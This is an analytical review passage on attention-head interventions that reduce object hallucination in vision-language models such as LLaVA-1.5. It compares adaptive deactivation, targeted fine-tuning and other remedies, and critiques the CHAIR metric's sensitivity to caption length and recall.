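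Even a perfect missing-image test only measures what a model can do without the image. A model that can guess from the text that a strawberry is probably red may still use the photograph when it has one. A better test of grounding is to change the image and see whether the answer changes. Lietzow and colleagues' pictures do this for colour. When they asked about the strawberry in the picture, a model that relied on the usual colour of strawberries would have answered "red" for the blue one as well, but all five models usually named the colour shown.

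## What happens when the heads' text attention is reduced

If hallucination heads make the model invent objects because they rely too much on text, reducing their attention to text should make it invent fewer. Yang and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-1.5-7B while it described 500 photographs from COCO's validation set. In one series of runs they multiplied the heads' attention weights on text tokens by a factor between 0 and 1, and in another they multiplied the weights on image tokens by up to 3.5.

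Reducing text attention in the hallucination heads lowered CHAIR-I, the share of mentioned objects that are not in the image. The same reduction in random heads had much less effect. Increasing image attention did not help. Scaling text attention to zero also lowered the captions' BLEU scores, by at most about one point. BLEU measures how many of a caption's word sequences also occur in captions written by people.

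### Why more image attention did not help

Yang and colleagues explain the difference by the directions in which text and image vectors point. A head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, so changing the weights on image tokens can move the output only along directions that the image vectors cover. If the text vectors also cover other directions, no reweighting of the image can cancel what the text contributes there. To test this, they projected each set of vectors onto the space covered by the other:

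d = ‖X(XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY‖

The columns of X define the space, the columns of Y are the vectors projected onto it, and the bars denote the overall size of the result. The value was 3,636 for image vectors projected onto the text space and 15,689 for text vectors projected onto the image space. The researchers take this to mean that image tokens cannot represent some of what the text tokens contain.

The formula gives the size of the part of Y that lies inside the other space, so it does not measure the part that image tokens cannot represent, which is what remains after subtracting it. The result also grows with the number and length of the vectors in Y, and the calculation does not correct for either. The text vectors could therefore have the larger value only because they are longer.

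A simpler explanation is that multiplying the image weights leaves the text's contribution in place, unless the model normalizes the weights again afterwards. If a head's image part has almost no influence on the word "bench", multiplying that influence by 3.5 still leaves it tiny, and the text part still promotes the word.

If the model does normalize the weights again, the comparison between the two experiments is uneven. Ignoring the system prompt, multiplying the image weights by 3.5 would then give the same mixture as dividing the text weights by 3.5. In a head that started with 4.75 times as much attention on text as on the image, text would still get 58 percent of the attention. The other experiment reduced text attention to zero, which no finite increase in the image weights can do.

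### Switching text off when it dominates

Zeroing text attention all the time lowers quality somewhat, so Yang and colleagues do it only when a head relies heavily on text, a method they call adaptive deactivation. Before LLaVA writes each word, the method adds up each of the 20 hallucination heads' attention weights on the request and the answer so far. If a head's sum exceeds 0.4, the method sets those weights to zero for that word. For MiniGPT-4, the threshold is 0.5.

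Suppose a head puts 0.47 of its attention on the system prompt, 0.45 on text and 0.08 on the image. The text weights exceed the threshold, so they become zero. If the other weights stay the same, the head contributes as much image information as before. Even if they are rescaled to sum to 1, image attention rises only to 0.15, because most of the freed weight goes to the attention sink in the system prompt. The remedy therefore mainly suppresses the head and does little to redirect its attention to the image.

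Reducing the heads' text attention works well by the standard measure, CHAIR-S, which is the share of captions with at least one invented object. CHAIR-S fell from 51.8 to 29.6 percent. On Nocaps, a set of photographs with objects that COCO lacks, it fell from 43.2 to 35.6 percent, so the heads chosen on COCO also matter for other images. In MiniGPT-4 the drop was smaller, from 40.6 to 35.2 percent.

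The paper reports two CHAIR-I results for LLaVA from what appears to be the same experiment. CHAIR-I fell from 13.3 percent to 8.0 percent in the main comparison, but to 8.8 percent in the comparison of head-selection scores. Both are reductions of at least a third. The discrepancy matters only for the comparison with the second remedy, which reached 8.7 percent, slightly worse than the first result and slightly better than the second.

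Adaptive deactivation is fast because it needs only one pass through the model per word. Sun and colleagues measured 3.2 seconds per caption, against 2.8 for the unmodified model. But it is incompatible with FlashAttention, a widely used way of speeding up attention, because it needs the attention weights, and FlashAttention processes the sequence in blocks without storing the full table of weights.

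### Retraining thirty heads

Targeted fine-tuning avoids this problem by changing the model once, before anyone uses it. Yang and colleagues trained the query and key matrices of the top 30 hallucination heads, along with the final layer that turns the last running vector into word probabilities. Everything else stayed frozen. Training took 200 steps of 128 samples each on LLaVA's own instruction data, with this loss:

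L = Σ [−log P(correct word) + λ Σ log A_text]

The first term is the usual training objective, and the second penalises attention to text. The outer sum runs over the words of the answer and the inner sum over the 30 heads. A_text is a head's total text attention, and λ, set to 2, is the strength of the penalty.

Because the penalty is logarithmic, halving a head's text attention reduces it by the same amount whether attention falls from 0.8 to 0.4 or from 0.4 to 0.2, and further cuts always reduce it more. The penalty is also very strong if the formula is taken literally. Halving text attention in all 30 heads lowers the loss by about 42 per word, while raising the probability of the correct word from 0.5 to 1 lowers it by 0.7. The captions still stayed fluent, perhaps because the training could change so little of the model.

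The loss doesn't require the freed attention to go to the image, so a head could satisfy the penalty by attending more to the system prompt. Attention maps of the top hallucination head on example captions show a shift towards the image, but a measurement across all 30 heads would be better evidence.

Training the value matrices as well made the results much worse, with a hallucination rate of 20.86 percent (presumably CHAIR-I). Yang and colleagues suspect that training these matrices disrupts the heads' output space. The table compares the successful version with two controls.

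| What they trained | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 51.8% | 13.3% |
| 30 hallucination heads | 35.0% | 8.7% |
| 30 random heads | 54.4% | 15.7% |
| All parameters | 56.3% | 15.6% |

The paper does not state whether the two controls used the penalty on text attention, which affects how to interpret them. If they did not, they show only that more ordinary training does not reduce hallucination. If they did, the random-head run would be good evidence that the choice of heads matters. But the full run would be puzzling if the penalty covered the same 30 heads, because training all the parameters allows every change that helped in the targeted run. The earlier test with random heads is easier to interpret because it made the same change to both groups of heads.

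### What happens to the rest of the answer

Targeted fine-tuning seems to damage the text less than adaptive deactivation does. On COCO, BLEU went from 17.9 to 17.8 with adaptive deactivation and to 18.8 with fine-tuning. On Nocaps, it went from 24.6 to 23.1 with adaptive deactivation and to 25.5 with fine-tuning. Two doctoral students and an undergraduate scored 500 answers per method from 1 to 5. For freedom from hallucination, the original model averaged 3.25, adaptive deactivation 3.87 and fine-tuning 3.78. For fluency and descriptiveness, the averages were 3.99, 3.85 and 4.01, in the same order.

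The human ratings are more informative than BLEU. BLEU penalizes a model much more for using words that aren't in the human captions than for omitting words that are, so a model can raise its score by leaving out details that people did not mention.

The evidence on other tasks is contradictory. On MM-Vet, a set of open-ended questions about images, Yang and colleagues report that adaptive deactivation raised LLaVA's score from 31.4 to 34.3. When Sun and colleagues ran the same method, the score fell from 27.6 to 23.5, with the largest loss on questions that require knowledge. Sun and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 instead of 0.4, which switches heads off less often and so should have done less harm. The unmodified model's scores also differ, so the two teams must have run or graded the test differently. Until this discrepancy is resolved, it is unsafe to assume that the method leaves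 other abilities intact.

### What other remedies change

Later methods intervene at different points, and most report gains of a similar size. The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Method | What it changes | CHAIR-S | Other effects on captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive deactivation (Yang and colleagues) | Text weights in 20 heads, set to zero | 51.8 → 29.6 | BLEU 17.9 → 17.8 |
| Attention rebalancing (Sun and colleagues) | Text and image weights in 20 heads | 51.8 → 28.8 | F1 83 → 86 |
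| Head reinforcement (He and colleagues) | Output of image-sensitive heads, doubled | 49.7 → 33.3 | 83 → 81 words |
| SPIN (Sarkar and colleagues) | Output of heads with little image attention, suppressed | 44.4 → 17.4 | F1 77.8 → 74.6 |
| Text-part gating (Cheng and colleagues) | Text part of selected heads' output, weakened | 52.8 → 34.2 | Recall 77.3 → 77.8; 93 → 98 words |

The rows are not a ranking, because the teams used different limits on caption length, among other settings.

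When a head's text attention exceeds 0.3, Sun and colleagues multiply its text weights by 0.1 and its image weights by 3.5, then even out its attention so that single tokens stand out less. Reweighting alone lowered CHAIR-S to 32.1 percent, and the evening-out step alone lowered it to 48.6 percent. Because reweighting changes text and image attention together, the reweighting result doesn't show whether the extra image attention helps. Results worsened when the image factor exceeded 12.5, and above 17.5 the model produced only repetitive text.

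He and colleagues change the output of some heads but not their attention weights. Before LLaVA writes its first word, they find the half of the heads in each chosen layer whose output changes most when the image is missing. They then double those heads' output for the rest of the caption. The next step in the layer normalizes the combined output of all heads, so the doubling shifts the direction of the combined output towards that of the selected heads. CHAIR-S fell by a third in LLaVA-1.5, although the method did not specifically target text attention.

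Cheng and colleagues weaken only what a head takes from text tokens and keep what it takes from the image. At each word, they look for heads in which one of these parts promotes the word and the other opposes it, then choose those that depend most on text. They cut the text part by at least half if it is the one promoting the word, which they regard as the hallmark of hallucination, and by at most half if the image part is. The method more than doubles the time per word, from 61 to 139 milliseconds, and they warn that it could make descriptions less rich when the visual evidence is weak.

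The paper's own ablation casts doubt on the explanation. Treating only the heads that fit the hallmark gave a CHAIR-S of 34.7 percent, and treating only the opposite kind gave 35.2 percent, nearly as good, even though the text in those heads worked against the word the model was about to write. Weakening the text part seems to help whether it favours or opposes that word, so the gain may not come from resolving conflicts in favour of the image.

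### Methods that raise image attention

Some methods reduce errors by raising attention to the image, despite the negative result in the hallucination heads. In the comparison by He and colleagues, EAH, which strengthens image attention sinks in the early layers, lowered CHAIR-S from 49.7 to 38.8 percent without shortening the captions. Sinks carry little information, so this gain probably does not come from the model using more information from the image.

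Training gives the rest of the model a chance to adapt. RAVE, Leng and colleagues' learned correction to image scores, helped most where the answer depends on fine detail, raising the score on questions about scanned documents from 35.9 to 43.6. The average over nine benchmarks was 32.8 when the correction applied during both the question and the answer, and 31.9 when it applied only during the answer. Part of the benefit may therefore come from question tokens collecting better image information, as one would expect from the text-mediated pathway. The gain was smaller in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had learned to work with images before the researchers added RAVE.

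The effect also depends on which part of the image gets the extra attention. *InCue* (Wu, Yu and Latecki, 2026) gave LLaVA-1.5-7B a second copy of the tokens for the region that a question was about. Accuracy rose by 12.1 points, compared with 2.3 points when the same number of tokens was copied from the whole image. Raising the attention scores of the relevant tokens gave a similar gain to copying them. Multiplying the weights on all 576 image tokens, as in the test on hallucination heads, increases attention to the empty grass as much as to the dog.

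InCue finds the region automatically. It combines two maps of the image, one showing where the model attends and one showing where a small change would most affect its uncertainty about the answer. It then adjusts the image tokens over about six steps so that more attention falls where both maps are high. On V*, a test of small details in large pictures, accuracy rose from 61.3 to 66.5 percent in Qwen2.5-VL-7B with 576 image tokens, and from 70.7 to 79.6 percent in InternVL3-8B with up to 3,328 tokens. These figures use the best settings for each test. Adjusting the tokens also changes their values, so the gain may not come from attention alone.

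Wu and colleagues also show cases in which attention moves to the correct object but the answer stays wrong. Some objects are too small for their tokens to retain the necessary detail. In other cases the model follows its language prior, answering that a fire hydrant is red or a tablecloth is white while attending to one of another colour. Sometimes the model is initially so confident in a wrong answer that the correct one becomes more likely but still ranks below it.

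Invented objects are a further problem for this approach. To answer a question about a hydrant, the model can attend to the region that shows it. The dog photograph has no bench, so the model would have to check the whole field to rule one out.

### Fewer inventions or fewer objects

A model can improve both CHAIR scores by naming fewer objects, even if it gets no better at seeing what is in the image. Suppose a caption mentions five objects. Each of the first three has a 5 percent chance of being invented, and each of the last two has a 25 percent chance. CHAIR-I is then 13 percent and, if the errors are independent, CHAIR-S is 52 percent, about the same as LLaVA's real scores. If the model stops after the third object, the scores fall to 5 and 14 percent.

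Real models behave much like this, because they tend to hallucinate objects late in a caption. In tests by Sun and colleagues, lowering the caption limit from 256 to 64 tokens cut the unmodified LLaVA's CHAIR-S from 51.8 to 20.8 percent. This was a bigger improvement than their method achieved at the 256-token limit.

Yang and colleagues knew that answer length could distort the comparison, and they removed a step from a competing method because it shortened answers by nearly 40 percent. But they don't report the length of their own captions or their recall, which is the share of the objects in a photograph that the caption names.

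Their examples suggest that both matter. LLaVA's original caption of the dog has 76 words. Adaptive deactivation cuts it to 47, dropping the bench and the whole sentence about the background. The fine-tuned model's caption has 77 words and also omits the bench, but it describes the dog's agility, excitement and enthusiasm instead. Both new captions name only the dog, the frisbee and the field. The fine-tuned model also puts the frisbee in the air, while the other two captions put it in the dog's mouth. At least one of these positions must be wrong, but CHAIR does not count such errors.

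The fine-tuned caption shows why controlling for length is not enough. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (2026) examines a different remedy, training on preferences between better and worse answers, in four models. All four had lower CHAIR-I than their base model and their captions stayed long, but recall fell from 80.5 percent to between 65.1 and 76.2 percent. For three of the models, shortening the base model's captions reproduced much of the reduction in CHAIR-I. The base model's caption of the same photograph named about half of the object types that the trained models missed.

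Evidence of this kind exists for some attention methods. Sandhu and colleagues report that their add-on halved the length of captions and lowered recall from 78 to 70 percent. When captions were limited to 64 tokens, CHAIR-S still fell from 28.0 to 21.5 percent, but captions averaged 28 words with the add-on and 50 without it. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gain comes from shorter captions.

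A gap between the two CHAIR scores can be a warning sign. *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with a method that adjusts the model's internal states when the model is uncertain.

In that paper's tests, CHAIR-S fell by almost half, from 53.0 to 29.0 percent, but CHAIR-I fell only from 15.3 to 13.6 percent. The objects mentioned were nearly as likely to be hallucinated as before, so much of the drop in CHAIR-S must have another cause, such as fewer mentions per caption.

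Some gains remain under such checks. Text-part gating kept recall steady in LLaVA and raised it from 76.4 to 81.6 percent in Qwen-VL-Chat, with slightly longer captions in both. Head reinforcement lowered CHAIR-S from 45.3 to 37.8 percent in InstructBLIP, another 7B model, while captions grew from 91 to 106 words. Gains also remain for two methods that steer a model's internal states. *Rethinking Visual Neglect* (2026) compares only the first 64 tokens of each caption and still finds fewer captions with inventions in four models, with no loss of F1. *Adaptive Residual-Update Steering for Low-Overhead Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) considers only settings that keep at least 95 percent of the original recall, and reports that CHAIR-S fell by a third on average across three models. Models can therefore invent less without naming much less, but this has not yet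 been shown for adaptive deactivation or targeted fine-tuning.

### Larger and newer models

Adaptive deactivation helps less in better models. It cut CHAIR-S by 43 percent in LLaVA-1.5-7B, but only by 20 percent in Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and 12 percent in LLaVA-1.6-34B. If the LLaVA-1.6-34B test also used 500 photographs, the 12 percent cut amounts to 14 fewer captions that mention absent objects.

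Sun and colleagues tested their rebalancing on several more recent models.

| Model | CHAIR-S before | CHAIR-S after | CHAIR-I before | CHAIR-I after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL2-4.5B | 42.4 | 25.8 | 11.6 | 6.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 31.2 | 22.5 | 8.6 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.0 | 29.3 | 9.4 | 8.8 |
| InternVL-3.5-8B | 32.9 | 25.1 | 9.0 | 8.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 25.7 | 23.2 | 6.1 | 6.0 |

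The method works about as well in DeepSeek-VL2 as in LLaVA-1.5. In Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL-3.5, CHAIR-S falls by almost a quarter but CHAIR-I by less than a tenth, which again suggests that the models mention fewer objects. Neither score changes much in the 34B model.

All of these are open models from 2025 or earlier. The interventions require access to a model's internal states, so outside researchers cannot try them on the leading closed models.

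### Whether the preference for text causes the errors

Reducing text attention in the heads that Yang and colleagues selected lowers CHAIR, but this is weaker evidence about the cause than it seems. They selected these heads because removing them makes invented objects less likely relative to real ones. Text receives 83 percent of the attention they count in these heads, so zeroing text attention is close to removing the heads. The lower CHAIR shows that the effect carries over to new photographs and to captions the model writes freely, but not whether it comes from the preference for text or from something else these heads do.

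It would also help to remove the 20 heads completely. If that lowers CHAIR as much as zeroing their text attention does, with the same recall, then the heads matter but their attention to the image adds nothing. Another useful control would be to zero text attention in 20 heads that favour text just as strongly but have contrastive scores near zero, such as head 4 in layer 31. If a preference for text is harmful in itself, this should also reduce hallucination. Random heads are a poorer control because they favour text less.

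*AdaIAT* (2026), by contrast, finds that attention to the words already written helps a model name real objects. Its method increases attention to those words, with a strength set for each head, and significantly reduces hallucination. This is hard to reconcile with a general claim that text attention causes errors. It fits better with the evidence that text tokens can carry image information, in which case more attention to them could strengthen grounding. The paper also raises the concern that existing attention interventions make descriptions repetitive. The dog caption produced under adaptive deactivation is an example, since its second sentence largely repeats the first.

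Any remedy may also work partly because correcting one early error helps prevent later ones. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) reports that when invented objects were removed from the second sentence of a caption, later sentences contained fewer invented objects and more real ones. A small change at one word can therefore affect the CHAIR score of the whole caption, even if the heads have little direct influence on the later words.

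A test with edited photographs could distinguish better grounding from greater caution. Researchers would add a bench to the field behind the dog, then have the original and modified models describe the photograph with and without the bench. A better-grounded model would mention the bench only when it is there, while a model that is merely more cautious would leave it out of both captions. CHAIR would count neither of the cautious model's captions as an error.
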